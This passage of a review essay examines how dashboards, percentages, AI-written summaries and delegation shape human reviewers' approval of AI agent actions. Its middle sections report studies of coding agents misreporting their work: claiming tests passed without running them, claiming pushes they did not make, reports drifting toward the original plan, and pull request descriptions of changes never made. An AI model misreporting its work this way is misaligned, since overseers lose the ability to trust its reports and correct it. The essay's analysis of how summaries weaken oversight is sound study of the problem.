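The last of the four replications is the most relevant to approval displays. Forty-eight students answered a chain of questions about either how or why to improve their health. "How" questions encourage concrete thinking, and "why" questions encourage abstract thinking. The students then rated offences from −5 (extremely unacceptable) to 5 (extremely acceptable). The average was −1.72 after the "how" questions and −0.83 after the "why" questions, so the abstract-thinking group was more lenient. Data from 163 people in three laboratories showed a similar gap, with averages of −3.03 after "how" questions and −2.35 after "why" questions.

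This modestly supports the idea that abstraction makes people permissive, though one of the three laboratories found no significant effect on its own. All participants read the same descriptions of the offences, so the experiment concerns a reviewer's frame of mind, not the wording of a prompt. Žeželj and Jokić suggest that thinking about how an act is done may lead people to picture it vividly and react with stronger emotion.

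The doubts about construal level theory do not weaken the evidence that visible victims restrain people. The experiments with shocks, ladybirds and blurred faces recorded what people did, so their results do not depend on how the participants were thinking. Some of the findings also fit the theory badly. Extra miles should have made the ladybirds more distant, but they made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues found no effect of video on any of their three measures of abstract thinking, even in the group whose recommendations changed. Weaker feelings, doubt about whether the harm is real, and not having to face the person are simpler explanations, and more than one of them may be true.

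### When a clear view of the victim misleads

A restrained decision can be a poor one. Lee and colleagues call the painful treatment the "dehumanizing" choice, but it was also the one that nearly guaranteed a cure. The "risky" drug offered an average gain of 1.4 symptom-free years (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2). A sensible doctor might well recommend both treatments. If meeting the woman in person made some participants spare her the pain, sympathy may have led them to give her worse advice.

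Amit and Greene's *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012) suggests why pictures might tilt decisions this way. They studied dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. People who tended to think in images were more likely to reject the harm, and a task that occupied participants' visual memory made them less likely to reject it. Participants also pictured the person who would be harmed more than the people who would be saved, so mental images favoured that person. An approval screen that shows a photograph of the customer who loses a refund, but none of the customers who benefit from the clean-up, could bias reviewers in the same way.

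Courts face a similar problem with photographs of injuries, which can make jurors angry without showing who caused the injuries. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave mock jurors a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. Gruesome photographs made jurors angrier at the defendant and made the prosecution's evidence seem stronger to them. Both kinds of photograph raised convictions, so shock cannot be the whole explanation. Gruesome descriptions in words had no effect on convictions.

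There are also good reasons to hide people from those who judge them. Köbis and colleagues compare blurring to blind orchestra auditions, in which the jury cannot see who is playing. A reviewer deciding whether an agent may refuse a loan or close an account might be fairer without seeing a photograph of the person affected. Content moderators already use blurring, though to protect themselves from disturbing material.

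For approval screens, the main gap in this research is the lack of harmless requests. Every shock in Milgram's experiment was supposed to hurt, so it could not show whether a nearby victim helps people tell harmful actions from harmless ones or simply makes them refuse more. Similarly, a customer's photograph beside each proposed deletion might help reviewers block the deletions that would harm people waiting for refunds, or it might just make them refuse more deletions of every kind.

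## What totals, averages and percentages do to judgement

A company with a busy agent cannot have someone look at every action, let alone at a photograph of each customer affected. Managers look at figures instead. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and 0.2% of them are harmful. The dashboard shows a success rate of 99.8%, which sounds excellent, but it also means one harmful action a day on average (500 × 0.002). If harmful actions occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one on any given day is:

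1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

Over a five-day week, the chance of at least one harmful action is above 99%. Anyone who lets the agent run for another week because of the 99.8% figure is accepting about five harmful actions. Changes are also hard to spot, because a drop to 99.6% doubles the harm but moves the displayed figure by only 0.2 percentage points.

A success rate counts a misfiled invoice and a deleted database as one failure each. Reporting the average cost doesn't solve this, because an average of $2 per action could mean that every action wastes $2 of staff time, or that 499 actions cost nothing and the 500th costs one customer $1,000.

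A designer could fill these gaps by adding a count of harmful actions and the size of the worst loss. But people may also react differently to the same facts when they read them as a total or a percentage, and adding more facts might not change that.

### Insensitivity to large numbers

People notice a candle being lit in a dark room more than in a bright one. Psychologists describe many such reactions with a power function:

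felt size = k × (actual size)^β

When β is below 1, each addition feels smaller than the one before. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which β for deaths in wars was 0.32. At that value, ten times as many deaths seem only about twice as bad. But when participants read the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99, so their reactions grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

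Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this insensitivity "psychophysical numbing". To see whether it affects decisions, they asked students about sending a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. The researchers excluded students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in the smaller camp.

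In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a medical charity and stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then saw how many deaths each of three treatments would prevent, and only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of deaths prevented. Letting the students compare the counts seems to have removed much of the numbing.

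*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 participants in total. The plane experiment replicated both times. The other, in which students compared aid for refugees with road and employment programmes, gave the opposite result in all three attempts, with people preferring to save a smaller proportion of those at risk.

The two experiments differed in several ways, but the difference that matters for dashboards is whether participants were given percentages. In the plane experiment, they read what share of each camp's need the plane would meet, which was 45 percentage points in a small camp and 2 in a large one. In the other, they read only the size of the camps and the number of lives saved. Numbing may be strongest when the percentage is already calculated and displayed.

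If the same holds for harm, reviewers would worry less about 37 customers losing refunds when the display shows "0.9% of deletions" than when the 37 are part of a batch of 50. This is an extrapolation, since the students were deciding whom to help rather than authorising damage.

### One victim and many

In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) still holds that people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it less when it is one of many. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes a weaker version of this idea, in which concern levels off as the number of victims grows, from a stronger one, in which concern falls.

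People do more for a particular person they can picture than for victims described by statistics, which is known as the identifiable victim effect. In field experiments on charitable giving, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) tried to correct this by teaching people about the discrepancy or prompting them to recognise it. Participants then gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones. On that evidence, training reviewers to think in numbers could make them care less about the individual without making them care more about the total.

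However, Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports an estimated effect of zero. The margin of error extended up to 0.003, so identification explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in responses. A replication of a different experiment also failed. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,003 Americans online, and FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* records no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

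These failures weaken the case for the popular design idea of putting one named customer next to the total so that reviewers take the total more seriously. They don't invalidate the results on blurred faces, where participants gave their own money to a partner they could or couldn't see.

### Percentages and frequencies

The wording of a risk can affect even the judgement of people who assess risks for a living. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge from case summaries how likely hospital patients with mental disorders were to harm someone within six months of discharge. The researchers also varied how they expressed a patient's risk, and found that "2 out of 10" seemed much more dangerous to clinicians than "20%". *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that wording also affected what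 clinicians would do, as they were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

The two phrases mean the same thing, so this is an evidence-matched comparison. The researchers' explanation is that a frequency makes people picture actual individuals, some of them committing violence, while a percentage brings very little to mind. By analogy, reviewers might be most relaxed about an agent with a 0.2% failure rate, warier of one that fails once in 500 actions, and warier still of one that does something harmful about once a day.

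Stating the risk as a frequency did not necessarily lead to better decisions, since "20 out of 100" doesn't help clinicians work out which 20. The wording most obviously affects their criterion. It would also affect their sensitivity if one format made it easier to tell a 5% risk from a 20% risk.

### Samuelson's bet

Totals that combine gains with losses affect people's appetite for risk differently from the totals of harms discussed so far.

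In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague turned down a single toss because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 tosses. Samuelson thought this was a mistake, because someone who would refuse one toss at any level of wealth they might reach should refuse the hundredth toss, then the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first.

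The odds make the colleague's instinct easy to understand. He has a 50% chance of losing money on one toss. Over 100 tosses, he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer, because 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The chance of that is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300, and his average gain over the 100 tosses is $5,000.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, can explain both of his answers. Suppose a loss feels 2.5 times as large as a gain of the same size. The value he puts on one toss is then:

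½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

If he considers two tosses together, he has a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200:

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25

So he would refuse the tosses one at a time but accept them as a pair. Economists call this pattern myopic loss aversion, because people dislike losses and look at outcomes over too short a period. Benartzi and Thaler found in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999) that many people who declined repeated plays of such a gamble accepted them after seeing the distribution of combined results.

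*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) tested the idea with a harsher bet. In each of nine rounds, participants could stake money with a one-third chance of gaining 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it. One group chose its stake and saw the result every round, while the other chose for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. A single round loses money 67% of the time, but three equal stakes lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens 30% of the time. The group that saw results together staked 16.9 percentage points more of its money. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler et al., 1997), the investors who got the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least.

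Professional traders showed the same tendency. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, let currency traders try out a new trading platform without telling them that it was an experiment. Some traders saw prices every second and others every four hours, but both groups could trade whenever the market was open. Those who saw prices every four hours invested 33% more in the risky fund and made 53% more profit than those who saw them every second. Investing more was profitable because the researchers had built the fund to rise on average, and it would have cost the traders money in a losing fund.

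### How far the effect extends

*Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2016) casts doubt on whether these findings apply outside the laboratory. In the experiment, 597 Americans each received $325 to invest in real mutual funds for a year. They saw their returns either weekly or every six months, and either as a single figure for the whole portfolio or as one for each fund. Neither pooling returns over time nor pooling them across funds increased the share they put in equities, and the experiment was large enough to rule out increases of more than about 2 to 4 percentage points.

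In a follow-up, the original bet did produce the effect within a laboratory session. The effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the possible results to a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, or when participants had to wait a week or more for each result.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, dispute the first of these limits. They ran six versions of the task with 2,245 students, four to five times as many per version as Beshears and colleagues had in each wave of their follow-up. Students in the pooled group took more risk in all six versions, including those with the milder returns, by 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations. They could still see the result of each separate round, so missing information cannot explain the effect. It must come from grouping the results, deciding for three rounds at once, or both.

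These experiments took about ten minutes, so they don't rule out the objection about delay. Pooling probably makes people bolder when they decide and see results in quick succession, such as when they approve a batch of actions and watch the outcome. The available evidence suggests that pooling has little or no effect when the totals arrive weeks later.

### When the total is the better guide

Taking more risk after seeing pooled results can be the right decision. Samuelson's colleague would give up an average of $50 each time he refused a toss. A manager who switches off a useful agent after each small mistake similarly gives up the agent's average benefit.

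Pooling can also help people tell good risks from bad ones. Samuelson's bet and its reverse, which wins $100 or loses $200, both lose half the time on a single toss. Over 100 tosses, Samuelson's bet almost never loses money overall, while the reverse almost always does. Beshears and colleagues point out that pooling makes gambles with a negative expected return less attractive, so an accurate total could make a reviewer stricter about an agent that does more harm than good. The total would have to count gains and losses in the same unit, though, which a success rate doesn't do.

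Some of an agent's harms do not fit this reasoning. Someone who loses $100 on a coin toss can win it back on later tosses, but a customer who loses a refund gets nothing from the thousands of deletions that went well. The company may come out ahead while 37 people lose money, and averages can't determine whether that is acceptable. A severe enough loss can also end the sequence of actions. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying the company's main database. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place would show a success rate of 100.0%. At 500 actions a day, the chance of losing the database within 30 days is 78%. If that happened, the company would never collect the gains that were supposed to make up for the loss.

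The low risk over 100 tosses also depends on the tosses being independent. An agent that misreads a policy is likely to misread it every time, and several agents built on one model may all make the same error. The table shows what happens to Samuelson's bet when the results are linked.

| How 100 tosses are linked | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.04% |
| Ten batches of ten, with each batch winning or losing together | 17% |
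| One toss decides all 100 | 50% |

The average gain is $5,000 in every row. Someone who sees only that average, or only a long run of good months before the first shared error, cannot tell which row applies.

### Watching rare harms one at a time

Investors who saw results separately became cautious partly because many of the results were losses. In the bet used by Gneezy and Potters, two rounds out of three lost money. Most of an agent's actions go well, so a reviewer learns something different from watching them.

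Suppose each harmless action saves $1 and each harmful one costs $300. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, the agent saves about $200 a day on average. A reviewer who looks at single actions sees a loss 0.2% of the time. One who looks at daily totals sees a loss whenever there are two or more harmful actions, which happens on 26% of days. The daily total should worry a loss-averse reviewer more than the individual actions do. Over 100 days the chance of a net loss is close to zero, so a long enough total is reassuring again. Experiments hint at this reversal. Beshears and colleagues describe two gambles, tested by the economists Thomas Langer and Martin Weber, that had only a 10% chance of losing. Showing the results three rounds at a time did not make people bolder, and if anything made them slightly more cautious.

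Psychologists call a similar problem the description–experience gap. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read the odds of a gamble, and too little when they learn the odds by trying it repeatedly. One reason is that small samples often miss rare events. A reviewer who reads 100 log entries from an agent with a 0.2% harm rate has an 82% chance of seeing nothing harmful, and might then reasonably conclude that the agent is safe. Recent experience also tends to count for more than older experience, so one bad action can have little influence when it is followed by several hundred good ones.

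If an agent takes about 500 actions a day and about one of them is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 log entries, or three full days of work, to have a 95% chance of coming across even one harmful action, and would then still have to recognise it. A raw log can therefore lead to more lenient decisions than a dashboard line such as "about one harmful action a day". This can happen even to a reviewer who reads every entry with full attention. It differs from habituation, in which people stop looking properly at prompts they have seen many times, although the two probably make each other worse.

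## What summaries written by AI leave out and how they sway decisions

Few people will read 1,500 log entries to catch one harmful action, so most will read a summary, usually one written by a language model. The writer must choose which actions to mention and what to call them, and either choice could make a reviewer more likely to approve.

### How much of its work an agent reports

A coding agent usually finishes by telling the developer what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these self-reports with action logs from a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and the agents had no control over what was logged.

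The researchers split each report into separate claims and matched every claim to at most one logged action. They then calculated:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

The omission figure sounds worse than it is, because each claim in a report counts for one action at most. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so even a perfect report of that length would leave out 55 actions, for an omission of 0.93. The measure also gives every action the same weight, whether the agent looked inside a folder or wiped it. The researchers counted 1,148 tool calls (0.3% of the total) that looked like irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. They don't report how often the agents mentioned those, which a reviewer would most want to know.

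A second measure, recoverability, has the same limitation. The researchers gave a language model only the report, asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, and scored the list against the log on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.20. A list of four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. Reviewers therefore can't rely on a sparse report as a sign that they should open the log.

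### Reports that drift back to the plan

Many agents state a plan before they start. In sessions where the plan could be recovered, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone. Departures from the plan did not predict whether the developer would have to correct the code. But a report written after such a departure could describe either what the agent did or what it had planned to do.

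To find out which, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated a "repair" index:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

Here C is the share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the plan or the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports doing all three. The plan contains all three steps and the log contains two, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Repair is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

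Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. However, repair rose steeply as the agent's work departed from its plan (correlation 0.55). Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the correlation.

Part of the rise follows from how repair is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so repair cannot be positive. Repair can be positive only when the plan and log differ, but a difference does not guarantee a positive value. Where the work departed most from the plan, the reports did resemble the plan more than the work. The drift is therefore probably real but weaker than the correlation suggests.

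Reporting a step that the agent skipped could matter a good deal to people who approve a plan and later skim the report. Suppose the agent in the customer database example plans to check for open refunds and then delete the inactive customers. If it skips the check but reports both steps, the report matches what the reviewer expected.

### Claims of success with no matching action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims. Where simple matching rules could not settle whether the log supported a claim, they used a language model to classify it. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. The model marked 67% of them as supported, and the human coder marked only 36%. The two agreed 56% of the time, which is little better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 37 of the 44 disagreements,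 the model marked a claim as supported when the human coder could not find the claimed work in the log.

The researchers therefore treat their overall figure, 35.3% of claims lacking support, as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The hand-checked sample can't replace that figure, because it covered only claims that were hard to match and deliberately included every kind of verdict. The leniency matters less for the omission figure, since crediting agents too generously makes omission look smaller. The leniency is a warning to companies that have one model check another's reports, although the checker here was a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) and a stronger one might do better.

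Individual cases of agents misreporting their work are clearer than the totals. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it ran only text searches. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status. Some reported counts, such as 39 modified files, when the log showed a handful of edits.

A claim without support in the log may still be true, since the tests might well pass if somebody ran them. But a developer who approves the work based on that claim is relying on a guess. About a third of all the claims (32.0%) concerned outcomes such as whether tests pass, which are often what a reviewer most wants to know. Some newer tools link each claim to its evidence.

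Problems with how AI agents report their progress probably do limited damage in most cases. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, which identified progress reporting as one of seven recurring sources of trouble. Across all seven, most episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no lasting harm.

### Softer words for the same action

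A summary can mention everything that matters and still influence the reader through its wording. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested this with 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read short statements that described somebody's actions using either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, gives the example of Emily, who is described as working at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse".

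People judged the same action more favourably when they read a euphemism for it. They also rated the descriptions as largely truthful with or without the euphemism, and they trusted speakers who used euphemisms more than they trusted liars. Reviewers swayed by a euphemism may therefore see no reason to doubt the next summary.

In the last of the four studies, some participants also received factual details about the event. The choice of term then had less influence, but still some. Euphemisms often make a description vaguer as well as kinder. For example, "neutralising" a person could mean killing or arresting them. The details remove that ambiguity, so any remaining effect presumably comes from tone. Likewise, "clean up" should mislead reviewers less when they also see the number of records, the permanence of the deletion and the 37 refunds.

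*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* covers studies with 3,081 participants, who thought bribery and fraud less serious, and were less inclined to punish them, when they read softer labels. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) reports that this influence persisted even after participants read an accurate description. If an approval screen opens with a euphemism, the facts further down may therefore not undo the first impression.

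The effect of softer wording can be small. Gorodnicheva and colleagues had 38 people rate 40 short stories about misconduct in different wordings, for example with "conceal" in place of "lie", and the softer words made the misconduct seem less severe. In an earlier test of the stories on 50 other people, the average inappropriateness rating was 2.01 with euphemisms and 2.14 without, on a scale from 1 to 3.

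*‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* reports an experiment on company practices in which euphemisms made unethical conduct more acceptable and also led people to judge ethical conduct more favourably. If approval prompts work the same way, soft wording would raise a reviewer's criterion for rejecting any action, good or bad, which could help a reviewer who is too strict.

These participants rated the conduct of strangers, mostly in invented stories, and none of them had to allow or refuse anything. Walker pointed out that his participants knew nothing about the speaker's motives. A reviewer who knows that the agent is describing its own work might be more sceptical.

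### Review summaries and buying decisions

Deciding whether to buy something is closer to approval than moral judgement is, because the reader has to say yes or no. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios after reading either an original customer review or an AI summary of it. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original. The university describes them as "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms.

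Alessa and colleagues chose examples with extreme changes of tone. They explain in a reply to referees that they used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a badly slanted summary, not to an ordinary one. The models in the wider study were also small or old. Three had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the only closed commercial model was GPT-3.5-turbo.

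The same project shows how rare such summaries were. For an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, four models summarised 1,000 product reviews that the researchers had not picked for their tone. Another model labelled each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table totals the changes in each direction.

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary less positive | Neutral or negative review became positive |
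|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

The shifts went in both directions, most often from positive to neutral. About 4% of summaries had the kind of change in the purchase experiment (last column).

Some of these changes may be labelling mistakes. In a test, the labelling model matched customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews. If it erred independently on each review and its summary, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label, which is close to the total share of changes for three of the four models. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review that is hard to classify will often have a summary that is too. One referee also objected that the study has no human summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether people would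 have done better.

Summaries that combine many reviews may lean more consistently towards praise. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, scored the tone of TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels on a scale from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the customer reviews 0.71, with the largest gaps for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Flattering language could cause a gap of this size, but so could describing only the majority view. If 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.6, the average is about 0.72, while an accurate summary of the majority view would score 0.95. That summary would leave out the unhappy 15%, much as the dashboard total obscures the 37 refunds.

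The best test of how slanted summaries affect real decisions is a randomised trial presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in March 2026. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a car-sales site in Asia for nine months and randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to one of seven versions of its product pages. One version had no review summary. The other six had either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or one that listed only strengths. Each summary was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by human editors, or left unlabelled.

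| Summary on the page | Dealer appointments, per shopper and car viewed | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths only, no label | 2.70% | 85 |
| Balanced, "human editor" label | 2.41% | 97 |
| Strengths only, "human editor" label | 2.70% | 110 |
| Balanced, "AI" label | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only, "AI" label | 2.47% | 87 |

Each group had roughly 22,000 shoppers. Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments by 0.19 percentage points, and the difference in purchases could easily be due to chance. With an AI label, leaving them out reduced appointments but more than doubled purchases. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believed an AI system had read many reviews, and that this made the weaknesses it listed more frightening when they had to pay about $62,000.

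Holtz (2026) warns in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a commentary on the conference papers, that with so many groups some differences will look significant by chance, and that the effect of the AI label may not generalize. Even so, the trial gives little support to the idea that a one-sided summary changes decisions by anything like 32 points. But car buyers can read the reviews themselves and question a dealer. Someone reviewing an AI's actions with only a summary would probably be easier to sway.

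### Descriptions of code changes

Software projects keep public records of real approval decisions. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which contains the changes and a description of them, and the project's maintainers either merge or reject it.

Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, studied an early version of GitHub's Copilot that wrote part of the description when asked. They found that maintainers merged 84% of the 18,256 pull requests with AI-written text and 71% of 54,188 others from the same projects. After adjusting for measured differences between the two groups, they estimate that AI text made a merge 1.57 times as likely and shortened the review by 19.3 hours. The 1.57 must refer to odds, since 1.57 times 71% is more than 100%, and it corresponds to a merge rate of about 80% instead of 71%.

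A higher merge rate could have several explanations. Developers who tried a new tool during its limited release may have written better code. Clearer descriptions may have helped maintainers recognise good changes, or fluent ones may have made them less careful. The researchers would have needed to know which merged changes were faulty to tell these explanations apart.

Coding agents now often write both the code changes in a pull request and the description of them, which makes mismatches between the two more of a concern. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored how well each description fitted the code by checking, for example, whether a request that mentioned tests had changed any test files. By this score, 1.7% of the descriptions were badly mismatched.

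The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made, about twice the share that understated the extent of the changes (22.0%). Another 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatched requests. Maintainers accepted only 8 of those. For the other four agents together, they accepted 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the rest. Gong and colleagues advise maintainers to check for, among other things, empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of Copilot's requests may have been unfinished drafts that any maintainer would close.

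Agents also differ in how often maintainers accept their work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for mismatched requests after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

Their score detects crude mismatches but misses many others. In a hand-checked sample, it found 55% of the clearly mismatched descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false positives. Subtle misstatements are the most likely to get past both the score and a maintainer. Maintainers can at least compare the description with the code beside it, which most people approving agent actions cannot do.

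### Faithful short summaries and slanted ones

A short summary is faithful if the facts it leaves out would not change the decision. It is slanted if its selection or wording pushes the reader towards one answer. Length has little to do with it, as two descriptions of the deletion in the customer database show:

- "Permanently deletes 4,120 inactive customers, including 37 who are owed refunds."
- "Tidies up 4,120 inactive customer records to keep the database manageable."

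Both summaries are one sentence long and contain no false statements. The first leaves out nearly everything the agent did to find those customers, but a reviewer could still make a sound decision from it.

The finding that agents report one action in eleven shows that their summaries are brief, but a brief summary can be either neutral or slanted. Reports that drift towards the plan or claim success without support are better evidence of slant, because these errors tend to make the work look more orderly or more complete than it does in the log. Neither study of agents' reports measured whether the reports led people to approve more often.

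The euphemism experiments and the UC San Diego purchase experiment measured how readers respond to slant that researchers had built or selected. They didn't measure how often agents' summaries are slanted, or how a faithful summary would affect readers. The closest comparison for a faithful summary is between the car shoppers who saw a balanced, unlabelled summary and those who saw none, and their appointment rates were almost identical. The higher merge rates in the Copilot study could come from faithful descriptions, slanted ones or a mixture. Hossain and colleagues tested a faithful summary on reviewers of agent actions, but its benefit was uncertain.

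## How delegation and automation weaken the sense of responsibility

A reviewer can read an accurate summary of a deletion, understand that it will make 37 customers lose their refunds, and still approve it. She may see the deletion as the agent's or her manager's decision, and her own part as letting the work continue. More information would not change her answer, because she already understands the consequences. Psychologists have studied this weakened sense of responsibility for decades, but mostly in people who obeyed orders, gave them or decided in groups. Much of the evidence therefore applies to approving AI actions only by analogy.

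### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura starts from the idea that most people refrain from harming others because they expect to condemn themselves for it. This restraint isn't always active, and he calls the ways people keep it inactive "moral disengagement". They can describe the act in softer words, as when soldiers call bombing "servicing the target". They can also obscure their own part in it, ignore or play down the harm, for example when the victims are out of sight, or degrade and blame the victims. Unlike soft wording and unseen victims, obscuring one's own part can leave the act and its harm in full view.

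People displace responsibility when they attribute their actions to an authority. Milgram's experimenter told participants that he took responsibility for the consequences, and Bandura treats this as one reason they continued. People diffuse responsibility when they divide up a harmful task or decide on it as a group. Bandura describes a prison guard who pointed out that he had never pulled the trigger at the 126 executions he worked, where his only job was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair.

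Bandura and two colleagues tested diffusion of responsibility in 1975. Participants supervised a team of problem solvers and punished poor performance with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Supervisors who set the shocks as a group chose stronger ones than those who set them individually. Supervisors also chose stronger shocks when the researchers had described the team in dehumanising terms, and much stronger ones still when both conditions applied.

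Bandura thinks that people morally disengage most easily when they are intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. A reviewer of agent actions is partly in this position, because somebody else set the task and software will delete the records. But she does decide whether to approve the deletion, and nobody has told her that someone else will take responsibility for the result, as the experimenter told participants in Milgram's study.

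Conscientiousness may not do much to make reviewers feel responsible for what they approve. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and argues that someone can be very dutiful without feeling accountable at all. A reviewer who clears her queue on time and follows the checklist may feel responsible for doing her job but not for the refunds she approves.

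Bandura also describes officials who arrange not to know things. He quotes a US secretary of state who told an adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." Similarly, a manager may prefer a dashboard to a list of affected customers so that she doesn't have to know about them. Her permissiveness would then be a cause of the abstract display, rather than an effect of it as is usually feared.

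### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, applied these ideas to interfaces. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) concerns weapons that need human input only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) extends the argument to any interface through which people can harm others, including medical interfaces.

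She uses "moral buffer" to mean an interface or process that adds distance and ambiguity between people and the harm they authorise, which makes moral disengagement easier. The effect comes partly from remoteness and partly from people's tendency to treat the computer as an agent that can be blamed. They are most likely to do this when a system acts largely by itself and gives little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software.

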